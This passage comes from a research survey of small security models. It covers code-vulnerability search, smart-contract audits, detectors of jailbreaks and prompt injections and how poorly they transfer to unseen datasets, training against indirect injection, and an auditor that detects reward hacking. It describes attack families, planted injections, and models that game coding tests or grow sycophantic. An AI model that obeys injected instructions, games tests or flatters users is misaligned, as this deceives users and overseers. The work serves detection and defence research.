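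Repository size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 84.3% on the 20 repositories smaller than 100 kilobytes, where 15 commands can cover most of the code. GPT-5.5 did better than any Antares model on repositories over 10 megabytes, which account for nearly half of the tasks. The type of flaw matters too. According to Cisco's documentation for the smallest model, fdtn-ai's *antares-350m*, the model does best when a text search can find a telltale pattern in the code. It does poorly on wrong permissions, faulty locking and memory leaks, which require understanding what the code does.

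The scores also depend on which files count as vulnerable. According to documentation hosted by FriendliAI, the benchmark counts the files changed by the security fix, apart from tests, documentation and configuration. A fix can change files that had no flaw, and a model loses recall if it leaves those out.

### Code without the flaw

Every task in the main test contains a vulnerability, so the scores don't measure false alarms. The benchmark has a second part with repaired code, but Vijay and colleagues did not run it. In *wardensight-1b*, an outside developer, emiluzelac, tested the 1-billion-parameter Antares on 500 snapshots of repaired code, and the model marked only 0.6% of them as clean. Even if it flagged every vulnerable repository, it would barely beat chance at telling vulnerable code from repaired code.

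This is probably because every repository used for GRPO contained a known vulnerability. "No vulnerability" was therefore never the right answer, and the submission part of the reward discouraged it. The share of tasks on which the 1-billion-parameter model named no file fell from 3.0% to 0.6% during GRPO. Adding repaired repositories to the training, and rewarding the model for reporting them as clean, might correct this.

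Fine-tuning on one kind of software improved the search but did not stop false alarms on repaired code. The same developer trained Antares on 584 searches that Claude had run in plugins for WordPress, a system for building websites. On 1,646 tasks from other plugins, F1 rose from 26.7% to 32.6%, and the model named about half as many files as before. It still named a file in all 500 repaired snapshots.

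Antares is therefore useful for deciding which files to read first when a reviewer already suspects a particular weakness. Cisco recommends it for this first stage of a review, alongside other security tools and human experts. It is much less suitable for deciding whether code is safe.

### An audit in four steps

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and often controls money. Its owner usually can't change it after publication, so an audit has to find the flaws beforehand. Putra, Saputra and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits*, divided the audit among four modules:

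1. A detector with 0.6 billion parameters decides whether the code is vulnerable.
2. An explainer with 4 billion parameters describes the flaw and how an attacker could exploit it.
3. A classifier with 0.6 billion parameters reads the explanation and rates the severity as low, medium or high.
4. A recommender with 4 billion parameters reads the code and the explanation and proposes a remedy.

All four models are versions of the open model Qwen3, and each stage needs less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory. The detector and the classifier learned only from labels. Each answers five differently worded prompts and takes the majority answer.

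Only the explainer and the recommender learned from a teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B. For the explainer, the teacher received the code and the human auditor's explanation, and wrote five versions of the reasoning from one to the other. For the recommender, it also received the auditor's remedy. The students trained on this reasoning together with the human text. As in Wu and Raghunathan's work on mathematics, the teacher already had the answer. Putra and colleagues do not describe any filter for reasoning that reaches the known answer by a bad argument.

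When the system runs, the explainer and the recommender each write five drafts. A Qwen3-4B without extra training then reads the code, writes questions that test each draft's claims, answers them, and combines the parts that pass these checks into one text. Checking several drafts reduces the risk that one plausible mistake shapes all the questions. But the same small model writes and answers the questions, so it can still approve a mistake it doesn't recognise.

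### What distillation and screening add

The table shows the percentage of 144 explanations and remedies that a 70-billion-parameter judge model rated as agreeing with the human audit. Putra and colleagues found that the judge's scores were stable over repeated runs, but they did not compare its verdicts with those of human auditors.

| Version | Explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation and screening | 43.8 | 76.4 |
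| Screening only | 30.6 | 59.7 |
| Distillation only | 25.7 | 27.1 |
| Neither | 11.1 | 18.8 |
| Best larger model | 28.4 | 47.9 |

Screening helped more than distillation, especially with remedies. The larger models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, had neither, so the comparison with them mostly reflects the method. Without screening or distillation, the 4-billion-parameter explainer did much worse than the best larger model.

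Putra and colleagues conclude that distillation and screening reinforce each other, but for explanations this depends on how the adapters are scaled. Adapters are small sets of weights added to a model and trained while the original weights stay unchanged. Standard adapters multiply the adapter's contribution by α/r, where α is a constant and r is the adapter's rank, a measure of its size. Putra and colleagues prefer α/√r, which keeps large adapters from learning too slowly. With standard scaling, distillation and screening together reached 29.8% on explanations, slightly less than the 31.9% that either reached alone. The margin of error is about 8 points with 144 test items, so it is uncertain how well the two work together.

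The modules also did much worse when run in sequence than these separate scores suggest. Putra and colleagues tested the whole system on 44 flaws and compared it with one 4-billion-parameter model trained to do all four tasks in a single answer. Each row shows how many flaws a system had handled correctly up to that step.

| Step | Four modules | Single model |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 42 | 34 |
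| Explained | 18 | 3 |
| Severity rated | 9 | 3 |
| Remedy proposed | 7 | 0 |

The four modules got everything right for 16% of the flaws, and most of the failures were in the explanation. Dividing the work probably helped, but the single model also lacked the five drafts and the screening, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

### A preference for medium severity

The classifier correctly rated the severity of 64.6% of 144 flaws. Always answering "medium" would have scored 55.6%, because 80 of the flaws were medium. The classifier got 64 of those 80 right and 18 of the 30 low-severity flaws, but only 11 of the 34 high-severity ones. It rated 21 of the high-severity flaws as medium, which could lead a developer to postpone an urgent repair. Three larger models that Putra and colleagues examined in detail rated nearly all the low-severity flaws as medium.

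They call this tendency severity centrality bias and suggest that an uncertain model avoids the extremes because training penalises confident mistakes. A simpler possible explanation is that medium was the most common label, at 55% of the data, and a model that can't tell the classes apart does best by predicting the most common one. Training on equal numbers of each class would help separate the two explanations. Voting over five prompts reduced the problem, raising the average F1 over the three classes from 35.2% to 58.8%.

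### Unfamiliar flaws

Vijay and colleagues tested Antares on repositories that were not in its training tasks. Those tasks covered 255 CWE classes and the test covered 147, but the researchers do not report keeping any class out of training. The results show that Antares can find new examples of vulnerabilities in new repositories, but transfer to unseen classes of flaw was not tested. The training data end in April 2025 and at least one test vulnerability has a 2026 identifier, but the researchers give no separate score for flaws after the cutoff.

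The ability to search did transfer to another task. The 3-billion-parameter Antares was given reports of ordinary bugs and had to name the files that needed changing. It scored 66.5% without any training on such reports, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained for that task scored 68.5%. However, a bug report describes a specific problem, so this does not test whether a model can recognise an unfamiliar kind of vulnerability.

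Putra and colleagues kept all flaws from one project on the same side of the split for the explainer, the classifier and the recommender, but not for the detector. They held out no class of flaw for any module, so they did not test transfer to unseen classes either.

The detector's 98.2% accuracy may not carry over even to familiar flaws from other sources. Putra and colleagues took its vulnerable examples from audit reports and its safe ones from 500 projects that held large sums and that they assumed were secure. They matched the two groups by number of functions, but a model could still tell them apart by style or subject. Larger models scored 50 to 74% on this test without training and 90 to 97% after training, as would be expected if the two sources were easy to tell apart.

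Other detectors have also scored much lower on code from outside their training collection. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained a small code model on a widely used collection of vulnerabilities. It scored 77.6% on other items from that collection but 51.9% on an independent set that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. They attribute such drops to patterns peculiar to the training collection.

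A direct test of transfer has to hold out whole classes of flaw. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *VulnLLM-R*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter detector by SFT on reasoning from two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, after removing reasoning that reached wrong answers. The fine-tuning data also included repaired versions of vulnerable code. They report that the detector generalised to CWE classes and a programming language absent from that data, while models that did not reason before answering did not. They avoided reinforcement learning because of its cost and because rewarding only the verdict could encourage shortcuts.

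This is evidence that distilled reasoning can help with unfamiliar flaws, though the original model's earlier training data may have described the held-out classes. Such transfer is not guaranteed. A later section describes a 2-billion-parameter judge that missed a flaw absent from its training data.

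## Detectors of malicious prompts, tested on attacks from unseen datasets

Detectors can also check a language model's input for attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. Published detectors often reach an AUROC above 0.99, but usually on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much of this performance remains on datasets not used in training.

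### The prompts and the probes

Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts belong to four families:

- Harmful requests ask directly for content that a model should refuse to give.
- Jailbreaks try to get around a model's safety rules, for instance through role play.
- Prompt injections try to replace a model's instructions. Indirect injections do this from inside an email, document or tool output that the model reads.
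- Extraction attacks try to make a model reveal hidden information, such as a password.

The detectors are linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. At the end of the user's message, the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B represents the prompt as a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is malicious. Training changes only the probe's weights. The labels come from the datasets rather than from a teacher.

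### Holding out a whole dataset

In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher splits all the prompts at random into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been tested. The training data then include prompts from every dataset in the test. Leave-one-dataset-out testing keeps the test dataset out of training. Fomin merged two password datasets with the same format, which left 17 datasets to hold out in turn. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of another prompt detector, also includes a test of this kind.

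With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets. The share of pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt that it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Some of this drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, since a score of 0.3 may not mean the same thing for each. But some probes also ranked prompts poorly within a single dataset. Among the unseen datasets, AUROC was 0.994 on SafeGuard but only 0.655 on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and code.

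Six datasets have official test sets. The table gives the percentage of test prompts the probe judged correctly after training on other prompts from the same source.

| Dataset | Content | Source seen in training | Source unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8 | 77.8 |
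| Enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard | Manipulative and harmless prompts | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The share of harmless Enron emails that the probe flagged rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A company that relied on the first figure could get about 22 times as many false alarms as it expected.

### How a detector can learn a format

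Suppose the training data contain 1,000 attacks, all written as emails with a subject line, and 1,000 harmless questions without one. A detector that flags every text with a subject line gets a perfect score in cross-validation, but it has learned only the format of this dataset. It flags every message in a new set of ordinary emails and misses every attack hidden in web pages.

Fomin's benchmark contains many shortcuts like this, because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. In one, every prompt is an attack written as an email with a subject and body. In the merged password dataset, every prompt includes the same instructions about guarding a password. A probe that recognises either dataset can give the right label without recognising the attack. The datasets are also easy to tell apart. A separate classifier using the same activations identified a prompt's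 source correctly 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

Datasets with a single label are only part of the problem. On five datasets that mix harmless and malicious prompts, the probe's accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when it had not trained on the dataset being tested.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that often match a recognisable theme, such as role play. A probe trained on these features gives feature j a weight w_j. Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset i and calculated

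r_j = min over i of (w_j without dataset i) / w_j.

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.1 when one dataset is missing, r_j is at most 0.05, so the feature depends heavily on that dataset. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% had an r_j below 0.5 with Llama 3.1 8B and 44% with Gemma 3 27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off.

A feature can depend on one dataset and still respond to a real attack if no other dataset contains that attack. The password dataset may be an example, since it supplies the benchmark's extraction attacks and accounts for six of the dependent features. Removing all 14 dependent features from the Llama probe's input changed its average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for the loss. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

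### Why the standard remedies failed

Fomin tried seven ways to make the probes less dependent on particular datasets. They changed accuracy on unseen datasets by amounts ranging from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7 points.

Four of the methods changed how much each dataset, attack category or class counted in training, and none of them helped. A likely reason is that reweighting doesn't remove the link between format and label. If every email in the training data is an attack, a subject line predicts the label equally well whether emails count for a tenth of the training or half of it.

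The other three tried to remove information about the source. One trained the classifier against an opponent model trained to identify each prompt's dataset. This raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but effects on individual datasets varied widely. Deleting the dependent features from the Gemma probe's input gave the gain of 0.7 points.

The last method caused the loss of 1.75 points by removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The results also varied by dataset, with accuracy rising 21.4 points on one set of injections and falling 34.4 on another.

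The probe apparently uses some of the same information to recognise both attacks and datasets. For example, an instruction in a tool's output helps to identify an injection, but also the dataset it came from. Removing this information makes both harder to recognise. Training data with harmless and malicious prompts in every format might separate the signs of an attack from the signs of a dataset, but Fomin did not test this.

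### A new dataset or a new category

A new dataset may contain a familiar kind of attack, so Fomin also tested detectors on unfamiliar kinds by removing every dataset in a category from training at once. The table shows the percentage of prompts judged correctly.

| Category tested | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
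| Indirect injections | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2 | 90.5 |

For jailbreaks and indirect injections, removing the other datasets in the same category from training lowered accuracy by at most one point, so those datasets had evidently helped little. Accuracy on one set of email injections rose by 9.9 points without them. The removal hurt accuracy more on harmful requests, because the two datasets in that category are very similar and training on each had helped with the other.

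The jailbreak test may be easier than it looks, because the probe had probably seen other jailbreaks in training. Some of the mixed datasets contain jailbreaks, but Fomin does not list those datasets in the jailbreak category. The source and format of the prompts also change along with the attack, unlike in the experiments with altered code.

A test can be too easy if only the attacks are held out. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. In each test, its developers left one of four families of attack out of the training data, and on average AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the missing family with no false alarms. However, they drew the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same pool, so AdvGuard could have succeeded by recognising the harmless prompts and flagging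 everything else. The four families also share a goal, so a detector trained on three of them may recognise the fourth more easily than a detector trained on injections would recognise a jailbreak.

### The size of the underlying model

Fomin repeated the comparison with language models of other sizes.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, unseen datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
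| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |

The four models scored almost the same in cross-validation, where the 2-billion-parameter model ranked above the 8-billion one. On unseen datasets, the two smallest models did much worse. Size may not be the only reason, because the large gain from 4 to 8 billion parameters also came with a change from Qwen to Llama. Going from 2 to 4 billion within the Qwen family added only 1.6 points, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.910 in a partial test, no better than the 8-billion version.

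The Gemma probe was the best at ranking malicious prompts above benign ones on unseen datasets, as measured by AUROC, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it classified only 68.3% of prompts correctly, compared with 81.8% for the Llama 8B probe. Results on individual datasets varied widely. On InjecAgent, which plants instructions in tool outputs, the Llama 8B probe caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

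### Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard

A linear probe adds a few thousand weights to a model not trained for detection, so Fomin's main results do not show how a fine-tuned small verifier would transfer. Fomin also tested two fine-tuned detectors from Meta.

Prompt Guard 2 labels a text as harmless or malicious. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, its two versions have 86 and 22 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary embedding table. To reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text, Meta penalized extreme scores for harmless prompts during training. Llama Guard classifies prompts and replies by type of harm. The original model, introduced in *Llama Guard* (2023), has 7 billion parameters. Fomin tested version 3, which has 8 billion.

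The table compares each detector with the Llama 8B probe, whose threshold is set to give the same share of false alarms as that detector. The last four columns show the percentage of attacks caught. The probe had not trained on the dataset it was tested on.

| Detector | False alarms, % | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.4 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 |
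| Probe | 0.4 | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 3.0 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| Probe | 3.0 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |

Prompt Guard 2 beat the probe on every family except harmful requests, although Fomin writes in the introduction that the probe did better on indirect injections. Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to flag only explicit attempts to override instructions, so harmful requests are outside its purpose. Its perfect score on extraction is hard to interpret because all the extraction prompts include the same instructions about a password, and none of the harmless prompts do. It might be detecting those instructions rather than the attack.

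Llama Guard was much better than the probe at catching harmful requests, the task Meta trained it for, and much worse at everything else. Neither Meta detector had a strict test on unseen data, because Meta trains on public datasets that may overlap with Fomin's.

Meta tested Prompt Guard 2 on a private benchmark built from datasets absent from training. The larger version caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with a 1% false alarm rate. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) tested the same version on injections aimed at agents that browse the web, and the detector caught only 2.6% of them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that every guard model it tested did worse on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 public ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 points.

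### Fine-tuned detectors on the output of tools

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 fine-tuned detectors, all but one with fewer than 600 million parameters. The test texts came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate assistants that use tools such as calendars and shop databases. Liu first ran the correct tool calls for each task without any attack to get outputs known to be harmless. Liu then planted injections in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled any output that changed as injected.

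The table shows the percentage of injections that four of the detectors caught at a 1% false alarm rate, along with their results on BIPIA. The sizes include the vocabulary table.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, 184M | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 279M | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 |
| Prismor, 1.5B | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 |
| Horizon-Labs, 308M | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 |

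Across all the detectors, rank on BIPIA was unrelated to rank on AgentDojo. PIGuard led on BIPIA because its training data include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks in this test. At its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, including a message that only confirmed a password change.

PIGuard's training data include 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections with wording it had trained on and 55.8% of those with new wording, so training on the wording did not help it detect attacks in an unfamiliar kind of document.

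Horizon-Labs led on both simulations, although Liu found none of their attack texts in the detector's training sources. Its developers had trained it on other injections planted in documents and tool outputs. A small fine-tuned detector can therefore catch attacks with new wording if it was trained on attacks of the same form. Liu's test used fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would probably get more attacks through.

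### Thresholds on unfamiliar prompts

A detector that ranks prompts well can still fail at its chosen threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 12 jailbreak families absent from the training data. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.95, depending on the model, but with a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms, the probes caught only 19 to 42% of the attacks.

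Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a detector that missed all 60 prompts from one unfamiliar attack family at its default threshold and caught all 60 at a much lower one. The right threshold also depends on the kind of harmless prompts the detector receives. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with stored examples, and set its threshold so that it flagged 5% of harmless curated instructions. At that threshold, it flagged 12 to 27% of harmless prompts from real users.

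Adding examples of a missed attack can help a detector catch it, but may weaken detection of other attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's stored attacks with examples resembling one family, detection of that family on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the target family, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

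### A teacher's signal against injections

Fomin's probes learn from one label per prompt. A denser signal might teach a model more about which part of a text is an attack. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, compared on-policy distillation with GRPO as defences against indirect injection. They trained Qwen3.6-27B to carry out the user's task and ignore planted instructions, but not to judge whether a text contains any.

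Each training example has two versions, one with an injection and one without. The student writes a response to the version with the injection. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the clean version and scores each token the student wrote. As in Sang and colleagues' procedure, the signal is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the token to the student's, but here the two models receive different inputs.

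In one test case, the user asks for an explanation of biodiversity, and an attacker has added a request for a sentence about the seasons. Suppose a student in training writes both. The teacher assigns the explanation's tokens about the same probabilities as the student does, so their signal is near zero. The teacher's input doesn't include the attacker's request, so the teacher assigns the extra sentence a low probability. If it gives a word there a probability of 0.01 and the student gives it 0.5, the signal for that word is log(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9. GRPO would give the whole response one low score, which would penalise the good explanation too.

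Wu and Raghunathan also used the same model as teacher and student, but they gave the teacher extra information instead of removing something harmful.

Peng and colleagues compared the result with GRPO, where the reward was another model's verdict on each response, and with Meta-SecAlign, which uses DPO on fixed pairs of good and bad responses. The first three columns of numbers show the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last two show the percentage of the user's tasks the model completed in AgentDojo.

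| Training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacker | AgentDojo attacks | Tasks, no attack | Tasks under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 97.9 | 26.7 | 92.8 | 74.0 |
| Fixed pairs (Meta-SecAlign) | 28.9 | 94.0 | 5.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| GRPO | 15.0 | 61.2 | 0.7 | 82.5 | 79.2 |
| On-policy distillation (SecOPD) | 1.3 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 90.7 | 79.8 |

Peng and colleagues trained the adaptive attacker, a 4-billion-parameter model, separately against each defended model. It gets ten attempts per example and succeeds if any of them works. On-policy distillation was by far the best defence against it, and the fixed pairs gave almost no protection.

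The ranking changed on AgentDojo, where the model has to call tools, a skill the defence training didn't cover. GRPO let through fewer attacks than on-policy distillation. The GRPO model also completed fewer tasks when there was no attack, but about as many under attack. Training on the fixed pairs let through only slightly more attacks than on-policy distillation, and the model completed many more tasks under attack. The denser signal therefore gave much better protection against new attacks on familiar kinds of task, but no clear advantage in a new setting.

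The comparison does not isolate the effect of reward density. The GRPO reward depended only on whether the model followed the injection, while the teacher's probabilities also carried information about how to do the task well. The GRPO run also trained on a larger share of attacks that imitate the markers between messages.

A detector that returns only a label gives a teacher no reasoning to score token by token. A detector that writes a rationale first could learn from such scores, but Peng and colleagues did not train one.

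### Reinforcement learning on missing attack types

Reinforcement learning can make a detector worse on attacks missing from its training. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tests a model that sorts security alerts, closing the false ones and passing on the real attacks. After one pass of SFT, the model wrongly closed 36% of 83 alerts about attack types absent from training. Six GRPO runs, each starting from this model, raised that share to between 43% and 86%. A second pass of SFT without GRPO lowered it from 36% to 13%.

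When the training data covered every attack type, GRPO instead reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16% in a single run. One hypothesis in the paper is that the reward encouraged the model to close alerts it considered unlikely to be attacks, and that unfamiliar attacks seemed the least likely. But 56 of the 83 alerts concerned the misuse of emergency access accounts, and this attack type accounted for most of the errors. The result may reflect a weakness on that type more than a general effect of GRPO on unseen attacks.

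## An auditor trained against a model that exploits its reward

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, happens when a model trained with reinforcement learning finds a way to score higher without doing the task better. This is possible because the reward only approximates what the developer wants. For instance, it may be a reward model's estimate of which replies people would prefer.

A detector of exploitation has the same problem as the prompt detectors that did worse on unseen datasets, because the next exploit may not resemble those in its training data. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (February 2026, later revised), Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained an auditor against a model that keeps changing its exploits. They report that the auditor can also detect types of exploitation it never trained on.

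### Two models with opposed objectives

A fixed reward model assigns a score R(x, y) to each reply y to a prompt x. The hacker, which started from Llama-2-7B in the original experiments, learns to raise that score. The auditor is a small network with 25 to 50 million parameters. Its input is h, the 4,096 numbers that the reward model computes just before the score, rather than the reply itself. Its output, A(h), is the estimated probability that the reply is genuinely good. A good reply and an exploit can get the same score for different reasons, and h may contain information about those reasons. Like Fomin's probes, the auditor can be small because a much larger model has already processed the text.

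The auditor minimises

L_auditor = −E_good[log A(h)] − E_hacker[log(1 − A(h))] + λ_C · L_contrast.

The first two terms penalise low scores for good replies and high scores for the hacker's replies. The third groups replies with the same label in the auditor's internal representation. Leaving it out lowered the average AUROC from 0.82 to 0.76. The good examples are replies that people preferred in the reward model's training data. The bad ones come from the current hacker and from a store of up to 1,000 older exploits that earned a high reward and got past the auditor.

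The hacker maximises

J_hacker = E[R(x, y) + λ_A · log A(h)] − β · KL(hacker, starting model).

With λ_A at 0.5, a reply that the auditor scores 0.82 gets a penalty of 0.10, and one that it scores 0.19 gets a penalty of 0.83. Training therefore pushes the hacker toward replies that earn a high reward and seem genuine to the auditor. The KL term measures how far the hacker's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and it discourages gibberish.

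If the auditor improved too quickly, the hacker would have little to learn from. Beigi and colleagues therefore update the auditor once for every five hacker updates at first, and later only when the hacker is evading it.

### How the auditor changes the reward

After this contest, the auditor stays fixed and the starting model goes through ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward:

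R_gated = R(x, y) · A(h)^γ.

The exponent γ is 2 for sycophancy and verbosity and 3 for code. The auditor's scores averaged 0.82 for 500 good replies and 0.19 for 500 exploits with almost equal rewards. With γ = 2, a reply scored 0.82 keeps 67% of its reward, while one scored 0.19 keeps 4%. GPT-4, which judged the text alone, averaged 0.78 for the good replies and 0.34 for the exploits. The formula assumes positive rewards, because shrinking a negative reward would help the exploit.

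The good replies in that test came from the human preference data and the exploits came from known cases of hacking, so the auditor may have told them apart partly by recognising their source, as Fomin's probes could. Beigi and colleagues drew the prompts for both kinds of training example from the same distribution, which controls for topic but not for who wrote the reply. The reinforcement learning results are better evidence because one model writes all the replies, so recognising the source would not help.

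### Sycophancy, verbosity and gaming of code tests

In the sycophancy setting, a model abandons correct answers when the user disagrees. In the verbosity setting, it writes longer replies without adding substance. ROUGE-L measures how much the replies overlap with a reference text. In the coding setting, the model can see the tests and may pass them without solving the problem. GPT-4 judged how often this happened, and hidden tests measured how many problems the model solved.

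The comparison methods include a stronger KL penalty, an average of several reward models and a filter that drops unusually high rewards. ODIN separates length from quality in the reward model, and InfoRM tries to remove information irrelevant to preferences. Length is in tokens, and the other columns are percentages.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length | ROUGE-L | Test gaming | Problems solved |
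|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 41.3 | 148 | 21.4 | 4.2 | 28.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.4 | 76.8 | 347 | 23.1 | 61.3 | 34.2 |
| KL penalty | 58.3 | 68.2 | 268 | 22.8 | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| ODIN | 51.6 | 63.4 | 195 | 23.4 | 42.1 | 33.5 |
| InfoRM | 47.2 | 62.1 | 208 | 23.2 | 39.8 | 33.1 |
| Several reward models | 52.8 | 64.6 | 224 | 23.0 | 44.3 | 34.0 |
| Reward filter | 55.1 | 50.3 | 241 | 22.6 | 46.7 | 32.4 |
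| Auditor | 38.4 | 77.2 | 162 | 24.1 | 19.6 | 35.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning doubled sycophancy. The auditor prevented nearly all of that increase and, unlike every other method, did not reduce helpfulness. It was less effective on code, where it cut test gaming by about two thirds but left the rate more than four times as high as before training. The revised paper gives slightly better figures: 36.4% sycophancy, 157 tokens and 18.4% test gaming.

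An auditor with 25 million parameters was large enough for verbosity, but sycophancy needed 35 million and code 50 million. Auditors with 5 to 10 million parameters reached an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.76, and increasing the size to 85 million added less than 2%.

### How much detection survived

To test transfer, Beigi and colleagues trained a separate auditor on each type of exploitation and tested each auditor on all three types. The table gives the AUROC.

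| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Verbosity | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Verbosity | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Test gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

Detection transferred well between sycophancy and verbosity. The sycophancy auditor had 93% of the specialised auditor's above-chance skill on verbosity, and the verbosity auditor had 78% on sycophancy. Transfer to or from code was much weaker, at 15 to 38%.

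The next table shows how much exploitation remained when each auditor adjusted the reward in another setting.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy, % | Length, tokens | Test gaming, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
| Sycophancy | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Verbosity | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| Test gaming | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |
| All three | 39.2 | 165 | 21.4 |

A single auditor trained on all three types did almost as well as the specialised ones, so a developer who knows which exploits to expect may not need a separate auditor for each.

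Transfer to and from code looks better here than in the detection scores, but it was about as effective as the KL penalty in the earlier table, which reduced test gaming to 48.5% and sycophancy to 58.3% without detecting anything. Training with the auditor also includes a KL penalty, so it is unclear how much of the auditor's effect came from recognising exploits.

### Why detection might transfer

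Different kinds of exploits may produce similar patterns in the reward model's activations. In a two-dimensional map of those activations, sycophantic and verbose replies occupied nearly the same region, and test gaming formed a separate cluster nearby.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found stronger evidence for a general sign of cheating in two coding models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding, with one sentence in each pair describing an illegitimate shortcut. They used the average difference between the models' activations on the two sentences as a "shortcut" direction. Scores along this direction separated programs that manipulated their tests from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. The result covers one kind of exploit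 and comes from the activations of the model that cheats, whereas the auditor reads those of the reward model.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested a narrower kind of transfer in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They trained a monitor on the activations of models that had learned only from examples of exploitation or only from ordinary examples. The monitor still worked on models trained on mixtures of the two, but the exploits were the same.

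The auditor's results do not fit well with the idea that all exploitation shares a single sign. A hacker trained only on test gaming became 22.5 points more sycophantic without any reward for sycophancy, but the auditor trained on test gaming detected sycophancy poorly. Training the hacker on verbosity raised its sycophancy by only 5.6 points, yet the auditor trained on verbosity detected sycophancy well. The extent to which one exploit leads to another in the hacker is therefore a poor predictor of how well the auditor's detection transfers between them.

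Similarity between the test settings fits the results better. Sycophantic and verbose replies are both prose written to seem helpful, while the coding replies are programs. If the sycophantic replies in training were longer than the good ones, an auditor could do well on verbosity by learning to recognise length.

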